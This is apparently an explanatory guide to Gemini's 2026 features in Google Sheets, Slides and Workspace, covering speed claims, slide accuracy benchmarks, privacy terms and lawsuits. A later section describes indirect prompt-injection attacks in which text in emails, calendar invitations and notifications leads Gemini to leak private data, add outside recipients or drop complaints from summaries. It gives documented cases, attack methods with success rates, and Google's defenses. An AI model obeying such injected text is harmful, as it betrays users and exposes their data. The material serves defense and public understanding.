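The next large change came in October. HelenTech's *Google スプレッドシート、Gemini が入力したセルの値ごとにウェブ上の情報源を表示。処理できるセルは最大 3,000 に* (2026) reports that Google began the rollout on October 20 and announced it on October 28. Gemini can now fill up to 3,000 cells in one request. It also responds faster and gives more consistent results from cell to cell, which should reduce stray labels. A list of 3,000 messages would have taken the manager 15 requests under the first limit and nine under the second. Google also limits how much each person can generate over longer periods.

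A bad prompt does more damage in a larger request. Someone who fills 200 cells at a time may notice after the first batch that Gemini is labeling every mixed message as praise. With 3,000 cells, the same mistake is repeated throughout the list before anyone checks it. Even with a good prompt, a 2% error rate would leave 60 of those 3,000 cells wrong. It makes sense to try the prompt on 20 varied rows first.

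The manager should also keep a copy of a column before refreshing it, because the AI function doesn't support undo and newly generated results may differ. Version history attributes generated content to the person who inserted it, so a colleague checking the origin of a label will find the manager's name. A note in the column heading saying that Gemini generated the labels is therefore useful.

### Citations in individual cells

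The October update also added citations. In the announcement, which Releasebot reproduces in part, Google promises "the exact web sources referenced directly within each individual cell". Previously, only people in Google's test programs could see the citations, by clicking into a cell, hovering over the content and clicking "Sources". The citations are available only in the web version of Sheets.

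Source links make facts from the web easier to check. *Gemini in Google Sheets is getting faster, smarter, and easier to trust* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a vacation spreadsheet with hotel prices, flight costs and places to visit. A traveler can now open the page behind a hotel price instead of searching for it. Sood adds that a source doesn't guarantee accuracy. The page may show the price for a different week, or leave out taxes that another hotel's price includes.

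A citation can also point to the wrong page. On Google's developer forum, a reply in the thread *Vertex AI Gemini w/ Google Grounding inaccurate segment citations* reports that some citations in a table of drugs led to irrelevant sources, and others repeated across entries with similar text. The thread is about the interface programmers use to build Gemini into their own software, so it is weak evidence about Sheets. But people often use Fill with Gemini on similar tables, where each row has the same kind of information about a different item. If several rows cite the same page, it's worth checking that the page covers all of them.

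Opening the source for every cell soon becomes impractical as a table grows. At 20 seconds per cell, 3,000 cells would take almost 17 hours. It is better to check the numbers that would change a decision, any that look out of place, and a random sample of the rest.

The citations cover only web sources, so they don't help with the manager's labels and summaries, which are based on the messages in column B.

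### The study behind "9x faster"

Google says Fill with Gemini is nine times faster than manual entry for 100-cell tasks, citing a 95-participant study that compared the two on such a task. Kim made this claim in March and Google repeated it in April, both times with the same one-sentence footnote about the study.

Google didn't disclose how accurate the results were with either method, or whether the times included checking and correcting them. It also didn't say how it chose the participants, who could have been Google employees, experienced spreadsheet users or people who had barely used Sheets. Google didn't specify in the footnote whether each person tried both methods, or whether nine is an average.

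With 95 participants, a ninefold difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and software would be expected to fill 100 cells faster than a person can type. The bigger concern is what the cells contained, because the advantage should vary a lot between tasks. Typing "Praise" takes a second once someone has read the message, whereas writing a reply takes minutes. Manual entry is also a slow method to compare with. To extract the area code from phone numbers, for example, an experienced user would write one ordinary formula and copy it down the column.

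In October, Google claimed that Fill with Gemini was up to 55 times faster than manual entry for certain 500-cell tasks. Sood and HelenTech both report the figure without explaining how Google measured it. Because it is a best case, it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure.

Much of the increase from nine to 55 times the speed of manual entry could come from the larger task. Suppose a person needs 10 seconds per cell. Entering 100 cells by hand takes 1,000 seconds, and Gemini, at nine times the speed, takes about 111 seconds. Entering 500 cells by hand takes 5,000 seconds, and Gemini, at 55 times the speed, takes about 91 seconds. In this example, the person's time grows fivefold, while Gemini's time falls by less than a fifth.

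### How checking changes the gain

Suppose that entering 100 cells by hand takes 90 minutes. At nine times the speed, Gemini fills them in 10. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking the results, which is one third of the manual time, the total is 40 minutes. As fractions of the manual time, this is:

1/9 + 1/3 = 4/9

The user is therefore 2.25 times as fast as by hand. This saves 50 minutes, but the speedup is a quarter of the one advertised.

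More generally, if filling is *f* times faster than manual entry and checking takes a fraction *c* of the manual time, the overall gain is:

1 / (1/*f* + *c*)

| Checking time, as a share of manual time | Gain if filling is 9 times faster | Gain if filling is 55 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 55 |
| 1/10 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| 1/3 | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| 8/9 | 1 | 1.1 |

Faster filling helps much less once people check the results. If checking takes a third as long as filling the cells by hand, the whole job can be at most three times faster, even if filling is instant.

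These figures assume that nobody checks the manual entries. People make typing mistakes too, and a careful person might also spend 30 minutes reviewing their work. Manual entry would then take 120 minutes, three times the 40 minutes needed with Gemini. A fair test would measure how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy.

Checking time depends heavily on the task. Labeling a message by hand mostly involves reading it, and the manager has to read it to check a label too. She therefore saves almost no time if she checks every label, and the benefit depends on whether checking a sample is good enough. Replies are more promising because she can read a paragraph much faster than she can write one. For web facts, finding the right page often takes most of the time, so a citation that leads directly to the number can replace several minutes of searching with a few seconds of reading.

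## Making and editing presentations in Slides

In March, Gemini could make one slide at a time. By the end of October, it could build a whole presentation from one prompt and revise all of its slides with another.

### How Gemini makes one slide

Suppose the marketing manager at the clothing company has written a plan for a winter campaign. She wants to email customers a size guide because the coats run small, and she has to pitch the idea to the directors. She already has a few slides and asks Gemini to add one about a small test of the guide.

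Kim says Gemini writes the slide's message and chooses a layout that balances spacing and visual weight and matches the other slides. It can also turn a table or a rough sketch into an editable chart or diagram. According to Google (2026), the manager can attach files for Gemini to use as a source of content or style, or let it find relevant ones in Drive. Google released single-slide generation more widely on April 1. The same release let people use "Enhance this slide" to change the layout, design or content of an existing slide.

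Google doesn't explain how Gemini turns these choices into a slide. In many research systems, a language model writes code that specifies what goes where on the slide, and ordinary software draws it. For the manager's slide, the code might place a title across the top, a bar chart on the left and two lines of text on the right. Gemini probably works similarly, because people can edit each part of its slides separately.

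### Editable slides and images

Slides can also "beautify" a slide by turning it into an image. Since April, this option has been available only from the Slide menu. The image can look as good as an ordinary slide on a projector, but it is much harder to correct.

Suppose the manager learns that customers who got the size guide bought 16% more coats, not the 18% shown in the new slide's title. If the slide is editable, she can click the title and type the new number. She also has to correct the chart, because its data doesn't change with the title. A text search will find the number on any other slides where it appears.

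In an image, the number is a pattern of colored dots, so she can't select it or find it with a text search. She could cover it with a text box, but the bar in the chart would still be the wrong height. She could also have Gemini generate the image again, but she would then need to check every word and number for new mistakes. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), a paper from Peking University and Alibaba, reports that slides generated as images often contain severe text errors, are harder to control and take more computing power. An image is therefore a poor choice for test results, though it is reasonable for a title slide with four words on it.

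### Turning a plan into a full presentation

On June 30, Google announced that Gemini could make a full presentation in Slides. *Create on-brand presentations in minutes with Gemini in Google Slides* (Hu, 2026) explains the process. The manager opens a blank presentation, selects "Generate presentation" and describes her pitch. She then attaches the campaign plan and the spreadsheet of test results. Gemini may suggest other files, emails and chats, but she decides whether to add them.

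Next, she can attach an existing presentation as a style reference. If she uses last year's pitch, she should check that none of its old figures end up in the new presentation, as with Dana's itinerary template.

Gemini may then prompt her for the length, tone, focus and audience. Her answers affect the content as well as the style. If she asks for six persuasive slides, Gemini has to leave out most of the plan, and the persuasive tone favors keeping the good news.

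Gemini then writes an outline, which she can edit or approve. According to Android Authority's *Gemini's latest update makes presentations a cakewalk* (2026), she can also ask for a shorter presentation, simpler language or more emphasis on one topic. Once she approves the outline, Gemini makes the slides in the background and notifies her when they are ready. She can edit them herself or ask Gemini to change a layout, a chart or the wording.

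### What the outline can reveal

The structure is easiest to fix in the outline. The manager can see whether Gemini left out the budget, put the request for money before the reasons for it, or gave three slides to a minor point. She may also notice that the outline describes last year's campaign. Fixing any of these later could mean rebuilding several slides.

Some evidence suggests that planning improves the result. *SlideLab* (Vats, Sharma and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into conference talks. Removing its planning step reduced performance more than removing any other part. For each slide, the plan gives a title, a one-sentence takeaway and the source of the content. A second AI model reviews the plans, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a person's review helps.

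Google added a similar step to Gemini Notebook in October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini Notebook adds review step before rendering slides and videos* that users can reorder the contents of a slide deck or video before the software produces it.

Other errors appear only in the finished slides. Text may run off the edge or cover a chart. A chart may have the wrong values, or an axis that starts at 15% and makes a small difference look large. When Gemini expands an outline entry into a slide, it can also add a claim that wasn't in the outline or the plan. Approving the outline therefore doesn't replace checking the slides against the sources.

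### How a qualification gets lost

The campaign plan contains a warning about the test. Gemini might shorten it like this:

| Stage | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Campaign plan | Customers who got the size guide bought 18% more coats than other customers. They also got free delivery, so the guide may explain only part of the difference. |
| Outline | Test result: customers who got the guide bought 18% more coats |
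| Slide title | Size guide boosts coat sales by 18% |

The outline entry is true, but it leaves out the free delivery. The slide title then attributes the whole increase to the guide, which the plan specifically warns against. Each step looks like ordinary editing and the number stays correct, so the manager won't catch the problem by checking the number against the plan.

The mistake could change the directors' decision. Suppose the company sells $500,000 worth of coats each winter and the campaign would cost $40,000. If the guide raises sales by 18%, it brings in another $90,000. If the guide accounts for only a third of that 18% difference, it adds 6%, or $30,000, which is less than the campaign would cost.

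Qualifications are easy to lose because they are often in a separate sentence or at the end of a long one, and a slide has little room for either. Asking for a "more confident" or "more concise" version makes this more likely.

The manager can fix this in the outline by changing the entry to "Size guide plus free delivery: 18% more coats sold". This is short enough for a slide title and doesn't credit the guide with the whole increase. She should check that the same wording appears on the finished slide. She can also search the plan for words such as "but", "only", "estimated" and "up to", then check whether the qualifications they introduce are on the slides. Putting the warning in the speaker notes is less reliable, because people often share a presentation without reading the notes aloud.

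### Editing the whole presentation

On October 30, Google announced that Gemini could edit many slides from one prompt, as HelenTech's *Google スライドの Gemini、複数スライドやプレゼンテーション全体を 1 つのプロンプトでまとめて編集可能に* (2026) reports. Gemini identifies which slides need changes. It can apply new fonts and colors, match the style of another file, merge several slides into one, or add slides to an existing presentation. It can also use files from Drive to simplify, expand or refocus the content throughout the presentation.

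Gemini makes these edits directly and then summarizes them in the side panel. This is riskier than the private suggestions in Docs, which take effect only when the user accepts them. The manager can undo the edits or go back through the version history, but only if she notices a mistake. If she asks Gemini to simplify all the slides, she won't learn from a summary such as "Shortened the text on eight slides" that the free delivery has disappeared again. It's safer to try a large edit on a copy and compare the two versions.

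Even a simple formatting request can go wrong. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) gives the example of changing the font of the body text on every slide, which requires the software to distinguish body text from titles even though both may be in ordinary text boxes. The researchers, from the Korean university KAIST, wrote 183 editing tasks for 28 presentations made by people. They marked which objects on each slide had to change, which could change and which had to stay the same. A task counted as a success only if the system made every requested change and altered nothing that had to stay the same.

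Their own editing system, which they tested with five AI models, succeeded on 66.7% to 74.9% of the tasks. It caused no unrequested changes on more than 97% of the slides where it edited the right objects, but the risk adds up in a long presentation. If each slide independently had a 97% chance of no unrequested changes, a 20-slide presentation would have about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of having none. The researchers didn't test Gemini in Slides, which may do better or worse.

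Gemini can also follow a request to redesign a presentation but choose a style that doesn't suit the audience. In TechRadar's *Gemini can redesign entire presentations with one prompt*, Graham Barlow describes trying to redesign a school art lesson. The new feature didn't work for him in Slides, possibly because it hadn't reached his account, so he uploaded the file to the Gemini chatbot, which made a fun lesson on perspective look like a corporate presentation. This is one person's experience with a different tool, but it's a good reason to specify the audience when asking for a redesign.

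### Tests of design and accuracy

Google's announcements about Slides don't include a test score like the one for Sheets. Outside researchers have tested similar products, including Google's NotebookLM, now called Gemini Notebook.

Some earlier tests, such as PPTEval from 2025, have an AI model rate a whole presentation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as content and design. *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific yes-or-no checks, about 54 for each of its 238 tasks. The source documents for these tasks average 34 pages. A check might ask whether a required result is present, or whether any text overlaps. One further check for each slide asks whether the sources support everything on it. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, answers each question separately.

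The researchers tested eight systems in early 2026. NotebookLM came first and Manus second. Gamma, a popular presentation tool, came sixth:

| Share of checks passed | NotebookLM | Manus 1.6 | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, logical presentation | 81.0% | 80.1% | 66.9% |
| Design and layout | 62.8% | 53.7% | 22.6% |
| Required content is present | 67.8% | 63.6% | 54.3% |
| Required content is correct | 56.0% | 46.2% | 47.7% |
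| Sources support the whole slide | 45.1% | 45.4% | 54.1% |
| Average of the five | 62.5% | 57.8% | 49.2% |

The judge marked more than half of NotebookLM's slides as containing something the sources didn't support. A single unsupported detail is enough to fail a slide, so most of the content may still have been supported. Gamma scored best of the three for staying within the sources but by far the worst for design, so a polished slide isn't necessarily accurate. The judge's scores may also be biased toward NotebookLM, since Google makes both the judge and NotebookLM.

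Chen and colleagues also had people rank presentations from five systems on 24 of the tasks. The benchmark's rankings had a correlation of 0.53 with theirs, compared with 0.30 for PPTEval's, where 1 means the same order. The benchmark's correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers left out its checks for unsupported content. The researchers suggest that the people ranking had no time to check facts, because they typically ranked all five presentations in about three minutes. The manager could also miss unsupported claims if she only skims an attractive set of slides before approving it.

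Scores rose quickly during the year. In October, *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* reported 82.81 on the same benchmark for Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max, about 20 points above NotebookLM's score. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers ran the model in their own setup, while the earlier test used finished products with default settings.

The October paper also gives a reason not to rely on one benchmark. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on examples from Qwen-3.8-Max, using tasks written in the style of PresentBench. The smaller model's PresentBench score rose by 6.5 points, but its score on a different set of presentation tasks fell by 2.3. Adding examples from a second model and removing those with layout faults raised both scores.

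Vats and colleagues had several systems turn 100 research papers into talks, and an AI examiner compared each slide with the paper. Kimi Slides, a commercial product, averaged 1.48 unsupported claims or other factual errors per slide, and Manus averaged 1.81. Research papers are full of technical details, so a marketing pitch might contain fewer errors.

PPTAgent, an open-source system, averaged only 0.98 errors per slide, but it covered 61% of each paper's main points, compared with 91% for Kimi. A presentation that leaves out more has fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers' own system did best on both measures, with 0.71 errors per slide and 99% coverage, but they also designed the test.

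They then asked 15 volunteers, including some of the papers' authors, which of four presentations they would use at a real conference. The volunteers, who didn't know which system had made each one, preferred the researchers' system for 23 of 30 papers and Kimi for the other seven. They also described faults that an outline wouldn't have revealed. Manus sometimes pasted in a screenshot of an entire page instead of the relevant chart, and Kimi often crowded its slides until the elements overlapped.

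## Privacy and security when Gemini reads private files

Gemini has to read Dana's email to write her itinerary, but the model doesn't learn the email, because only training changes its internal numbers. A model may later reproduce parts of its training text for strangers, so keeping a promise not to train on private files prevents one kind of leak. But Google's computers still process the email, and Google may save the conversation about it.

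Google makes separate promises to organizations and to people with personal accounts.

### Promises to organizations

In its Privacy Hub, last updated on October 6, 2026, Google promises business, education and public-sector customers that, without permission, it won't train generative AI models on their prompts, files or responses, and nobody will review this content. The training restriction is part of the contract because it is in Google's service terms. The customer in that contract is the organization, so the clothing company, rather than the marketing manager, decides whether to give permission. In April, Google said that it never uses this data for advertising.

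Google keeps side-panel conversations indefinitely or deletes them after a period of inactivity, such as 3 months, 18 months or 3 years, depending on what the administrator chooses. Employees can delete their own conversations unless an administrator has blocked this, and they can't see each other's, even in a shared file. The separate Gemini app has its own setting, which deletes conversations after 18 months by default. If an organization turns off the app's history, Google still keeps new chats for up to 72 hours.

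Users can easily share more than they intend when they send feedback. When someone rates a response in Workspace, Google also receives the prompt, the response and the source files or emails if the checkboxes for sharing them remain selected. Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months and use it to fix bugs and improve products, but not to train the models behind Workspace's AI features. Someone reporting a bad summary of a confidential contract can avoid sharing the contract by clearing those boxes first.

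When a user adds a Drive file to a notebook, Gemini Notebook makes a copy that isn't subject to the organization's sharing settings. The copy may stay available even if the owner later restricts access to the original. Gemini Notebook also lacks the security certifications that Gemini has in Docs and Drive, and Google's agreement for US health data doesn't cover it.

### Promises to personal subscribers

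Subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra have different terms, described in Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. Google promises them that Gemini in these applications doesn't use their content to train generative AI models. It also promises not to use Workspace content for advertising, and not to store prompts or responses without permission. The page doesn't explain what counts as permission or how long Google keeps what it stores.

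Google doesn't mention human review on that page. In its September announcement about creating files from other applications, Google wrote that people don't review the data. Subscribers can use most of those features, but Google made this promise under a heading about enterprise security, so it may not cover Dana's account.

| | Organizations | Personal subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Training generative AI models | Only with permission | No, but other terms apply to data shared with the Gemini app or Search |
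| Review by people | Only with permission | No promise on Google's page for subscribers |
| Advertising | No | No |
| Saved prompts and responses in Workspace | From 90 days to indefinitely, as administrators choose | Only with permission |

The exception is for the Gemini app and Search, which can use data from a person's Google apps to personalize answers through Personal Intelligence, a beta feature for personal accounts. Once Dana shares her Workspace data this way, the terms of the Gemini app or Search apply, and Google may use the data for training. The same applies to screenshots and other content she shares from her screen. She could therefore ask about her hotel booking in Docs and in the Gemini app and get the same answer, but the same email would have different protection in each.

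People in Workspace Experiments, a test program, have to check a separate privacy notice. Under a 2024 notice for an earlier test program, Workspace Labs, Google collected prompts, responses and feedback and used them to develop products and machine learning.

### What each control prevents

Individuals control their privacy mainly through the smart features settings, which they have to leave on to use Gemini in Workspace. These settings also control whether other Google products, such as the Gemini app, can use their Workspace content. But if Dana shares her itinerary with her brother and then turns smart features off, he can presumably still ask his own Gemini about it, because Gemini checks the permissions of the person asking. In an organization, administrators choose the default settings.

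Administrators can also turn off Gemini separately in Gmail, Drive, Docs, Meet and Chat. The Gemini app has its own switch. According to Google, an administrator can instead let people use Gemini but deny it some or all of the organization's Workspace data. Employees could then get help rewording a paragraph without Gemini reading their files. This data restriction is stricter than the source switches in Workspace Intelligence, which only stop general searches.

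Data-loss prevention rules detect sensitive material, such as credit card numbers, and can block people from sharing it. In supported editions, Google applies an organization's rules to Gemini's text when someone inserts it into an email or document. A rule can also label a file as confidential, and that label can trigger the ban on downloading, printing and copying that makes Gemini skip the file.

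A rule has to detect the material, though. One that looks for nine-digit numbers catches a copied Social Security number, but not a summary that mentions plans to lay off a fifth of the designers. In August, Google (2026) opened a beta of a tool that could help. Administrators write instructions, and Gemini uses them to classify Drive files. If Gemini misses a confidential file, however, the file gets no label and stays available.

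Client-side encryption gives the strongest protection because Google can't read the content. It protects a file from Gemini's searches, Google's employees and mistakes in Google's settings. But Gemini also can't summarize the file or use it in a draft, so encryption makes most sense for a small number of very sensitive files.

When outsiders can open a file, Gemini by default uses only that file and shows a warning that outsiders may see what it writes. Suppose the marketing manager shares a planning document with a coat supplier and asks Gemini to add a paragraph on prices. Without this protection, Gemini could pull the company's profit margins from an internal spreadsheet into a document the supplier can read. The manager can change the default in her search settings, but Fill with Gemini and the AI function can't use other Workspace files in a shared spreadsheet at all.

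### Keeping conversations for legal review

A company in a lawsuit may have to preserve its records and hand some of them over. Its Gemini conversations could be relevant evidence, for example if the dispute is about when a manager learned that a zipper was dangerous.

Google Vault is the Workspace tool for retaining, searching and exporting records. Google's Privacy Hub lists Vault as the way to manage retention of text that people have inserted into documents and emails, but it lists a separate retention setting for conversations in the side panel. A company that needs to export those conversations should therefore check Google's list of the data types Vault supports before a dispute starts. It should also make sure that neither employees nor automatic deletion can remove them.

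Administrators can also search audit logs to help establish who used Gemini and when, though the logs may not include the conversations themselves. For Gemini Notebook, administrators can export the data with Google's Data Export tool. These tools don't prevent leaks, though they can preserve evidence of them.

### Old files that too many people can open

Suppose that in 2021, a director at the clothing company put a file called "Comp bands v3" in a planning folder that all employees could open. It lists each designer's pay. Nobody noticed, because nobody browsed old planning folders or searched for "comp bands".

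In 2026, a new employee asks Gemini what designers at the company usually earn. Semantic search finds a file containing her colleagues' salaries, and Gemini includes them in its answer. This follows the permission rule, because she could have opened the file on her first day, but she had no practical way of finding it until she asked Gemini.

Stanford University IT's *Is Your Google Drive Sharing More Than You Realize?* calls this a "set and forget" problem, in which someone makes a file public for a temporary need and never changes it back. BetterCloud's *AI ready or not Google Drive best practices recap* warns that AI tools can now search any file that someone once shared by link or across a whole company. BetterCloud sells software for managing workplace applications, so it has a commercial interest in the warning and may overstate the risk from links. Gemini can find only what the user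 could find through an ordinary search, which often omits a file shared by link until the user has opened it, so shared folders like the director's are the clearer danger.

An administrator can limit employees to sharing with specific people, but people who already have access keep it, according to Google's *Restrict the access users can give to files*. Somebody still has to find the previously shared files and change their permissions. Stanford advises owners to use Drive's search filters to list every file that anyone with the link can open.

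An administrator could also sign in to a test account with an ordinary employee's permissions and ask Gemini about salaries, layoffs and passwords. Gemini may then find overshared files before an employee does. If it finds nothing, the account may still have access to sensitive files that the questions didn't cover.

### Lawsuits over Gemini's access

The main legal dispute over Gemini and email is about consent. In 2025, two Google users filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. They claim that Google once required people to opt in to Gemini, then enabled it by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, according to Wen, a lawyer writing on the blog Inside Class Actions. National Law Review reports that one plaintiff, Thomas Thele, alleges he never turned on smart features, received no notice of the change and didn't agree to any analysis of his messages.

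Google asked the court in January to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that it accessed their data or that they suffered any harm (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*). Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on July 7 because the plaintiffs had failed to show harm, according to Reuters (2026, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*).

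The plaintiffs had listed financial, medical and other information that Gemini "could have" found, but they hadn't identified anything it actually accessed or used. The court also found no immediate threat that would justify an order against Google, partly because the plaintiffs could turn the feature off. The court didn't decide whether Google had obtained proper consent. The court's test is hard for users to meet because Google is much better placed than they are to know which messages Gemini processed.

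On August 18, MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported that Gmail users had filed an amended complaint, again accusing Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as a choice. The question of consent is therefore back before the court.

In a newer case, eight parents asked a federal court in Texas on December 1 to order the removal of Gemini from Google's school products, including Workspace for Education. Stanciuc (2026), in *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms*, reports that they would also accept Gemini being off unless a parent gives verifiable consent. Their main complaint is that Gemini harms learning, but they also say administrators struggle to find all the switches that control it.

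Google replied that it gives schools and educators control over the technology in their classrooms. In November, it had announced that Gemini would be switched off in students' accounts by default. But a school can't keep Google Search without the AI features built into it, so the two sides disagree about how much control schools have.

### How an email can influence Gemini

If an email contains text that reads like an instruction, a language model such as Gemini may follow it as though the user had typed it, which is called prompt injection. This can happen because the model receives the user's prompt, Google's own instructions and the retrieved emails as one stream of tokens. The software can label the parts, but the model has to learn in training to treat them differently, and it can fail to do so. An ordinary mail program is less vulnerable because it displays a malicious email without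 acting on its text.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind studies the problem. In simplified form, they represent Gemini's response like this:

response = M(user's request, private information, injected text)

In the main tests, an attack succeeds if the model's response contains a working command that sends the private information to the attacker. The attacker controls only the injected text and doesn't know what private information the model will have, so the same text has to work in many different conversations.

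Automatic search gives attackers more opportunities. If a marketing manager asks Gemini to search her inbox for customer feedback, anyone who knows her address can send an email that Gemini might retrieve. A stranger's email shouldn't reach the model when she asks it to use two files she wrote herself.

An attack can do damage without stealing anything. For example, an email from a dishonest supplier could lead Gemini to leave complaints about the supplier's zippers out of a summary. The summary would look ordinary and well written, so the manager reading it would have little reason to suspect that one of the emails had influenced it.

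### Documented cases

Calendar invitations have been a recurring weakness because outsiders can send them and Gemini reads them when users ask about their schedules. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks in which just asking about upcoming events was enough for text in an invitation to make Gemini produce spam, phishing messages and toxic content. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that researchers also used such invitations to extract email and control smart-home devices, and that Google says it has fixed the bug.

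In January 2026, the security company Miggo published another case involving invitations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the flaw could bypass Calendar's privacy controls. Gemini could copy summaries of private meetings into a new calendar event and expose them to the attacker. SC Media reports that Google confirmed the findings and fixed the flaw. Miggo's report came about five months after the earlier research, which suggests that fixing one attack doesn't make invitations safe in general.

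A related flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google product that can search a company's Workspace data. Researchers at Noma Security found it in June 2025 and named it GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that malicious text in a shared document, email or invitation could leak data without the victim clicking anything. Google has patched it. The flaw wasn't in the Docs or Drive side panel, but it shows why a company has to consider every assistant that can read its files.

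The text can also arrive from outside Workspace. In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported a similar problem with phone notifications and Gemini on Android (*Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*).

### Google's layers of defense

Google uses several defenses because any one of them can fail. It trains Gemini to recognize and ignore injected instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five more measures:

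- Classifiers, which are separate machine learning models, look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out.
- Extra instructions around the retrieved text remind Gemini to stick to the user's task.
- The software removes suspicious links and refuses to load images from outside addresses, since a request for an image can carry private data to whoever runs the website.
- For some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, Gemini asks the user to confirm.
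- A notice tells the user when a defense has blocked something.

The notices also matter for accuracy. If only some of the emails look suspicious, Gemini leaves them out and tells the user that it excluded content for security reasons, according to Google's guide for administrators. If all of them do, it blocks the response. If a customer forwards the marketing manager a scam email along with a real complaint about a coat, Gemini might exclude the whole message, leaving the complaint out of her summary. When she sees the notice, she should look through the emails herself, without following any links in them.

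Google updates its defenses against indirect prompt injection as it learns of new attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variations to train and test its defenses. Fixed rules, such as those for links and confirmations, are the quickest to change because they don't require retraining a model.

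### What the published tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini with invented conversations that contained private information such as passport numbers. They used three automated methods to develop attacks, then measured how often the best attack from each method stole the information in conversations they hadn't used to develop it. They tested the Flash versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, without the other protections in Google's products.

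In every scenario, at least one attack method succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of the test conversations. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks paired with safe responses. At first, the improvement looked enormous. On a set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But a real attacker can adjust an attack to the new model, so the researchers let their methods do the same. These are the success rates when each method could adapt to the model it was attacking:

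| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from about 89% to 42%. That is a drop of about 47 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms, though Google describes it as a reduction of approximately 47%. The average matters less for security than the most successful attack, because an attacker can choose the method. TAP still succeeded in more than half of the email tests and nearly all of the calendar tests.

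The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether the protection carries over to an unfamiliar tool. The protection stopped Beam Search completely but barely affected TAP. Beam Search adds strings of random tokens, whereas TAP writes ordinary language, which is presumably harder to distinguish from a legitimate request.

Combining defenses worked much better. After the retrieved text, the researchers added a warning to Gemini not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%.

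Even 6.2% is high for an attack that is easy to repeat. If 1,000 people's assistants read the same malicious invitation under these test conditions, about 62 would leak the information. Google's other protections should make the real figure lower. But the researchers tested only attacks that needed one extra action, and caution that the warning may work less well against more complicated ones. The warning could also block legitimate requests, such as asking Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent.

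The researchers also found that more capable models aren't automatically safer. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. A later paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), supports their emphasis on attacks that adapt. It reports that such attacks get past many published defenses, and its examples include successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro when protected by four of them.

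Gavish reports that further training has made Gemini significantly better at ignoring injected instructions, and that Google now tests its defenses in complete applications such as Gmail and Docs. This is more realistic than attacking the model alone. But Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much safer the current product is than the 2025 models.

### Checking emails and meetings before Gemini acts

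The preview cards for emails and meetings can help even if Gemini doesn't recognize an attack. Suppose the marketing manager asks Gemini to email the sales team about the size guide, and injected text causes Gemini to add an outside address. The software waits for her approval, so she has a chance to remove the address before the email is sent. A card for a new meeting could also show her a description full of private details, like the one in Miggo's case.

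This works only if she reads the card. Someone who approves dozens of cards a week may soon start clicking "confirm" out of habit, especially since nearly all will be harmless. The most important things to check are the recipients, then any details she didn't ask Gemini to include.

The cards also can't protect her from a misleading answer. If a supplier's email has caused Gemini to leave out the complaints about zippers, no card appears when she reads the summary. If she then has Gemini send it to the directors, the card shows the right recipients and a message that looks fine. She can discover the omission only by checking the customers' emails.

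## Plans, usage limits and the end of the beta

Which of these features people can use, and how often, depends on the plan they or their employer pays for. In March, only Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and businesses in Gemini Alpha had access. On April 22, Android Authority's *Google's big Gemini-powered Workspace upgrades are out of beta* (2026) reported that the Docs, Sheets and Drive features had become generally available to subscribers and Workspace customers. People with free accounts still couldn't use them.

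Businesses using Workspace need a Business or Enterprise plan at the Standard or Plus level to use these features. The entry-level plan, Business Starter, doesn't include spreadsheet building, the AI function or the matching tools in Docs. Schools with Education Plus got Google's new Docs tools in April, but they need the Google AI Pro for Education add-on for spreadsheet building.

### Release dates, languages and phones

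Google released the features in stages, usually in English first:

| Feature | General availability began | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and matching tools in Docs | April 22 | English | Seven more languages, which Google promised "soon after" |
| Building and editing spreadsheets | April 22 | English, United States only | 28 more languages from June 18 |
| AI Overviews in Drive | April 22 | Web only | Android and iOS from June 26 |
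| Ask Gemini in Drive | April 22 | English, web only | 28 more languages from May 6, Android and iOS from June 26 |
| Full presentations in Slides | June 29 | English | |

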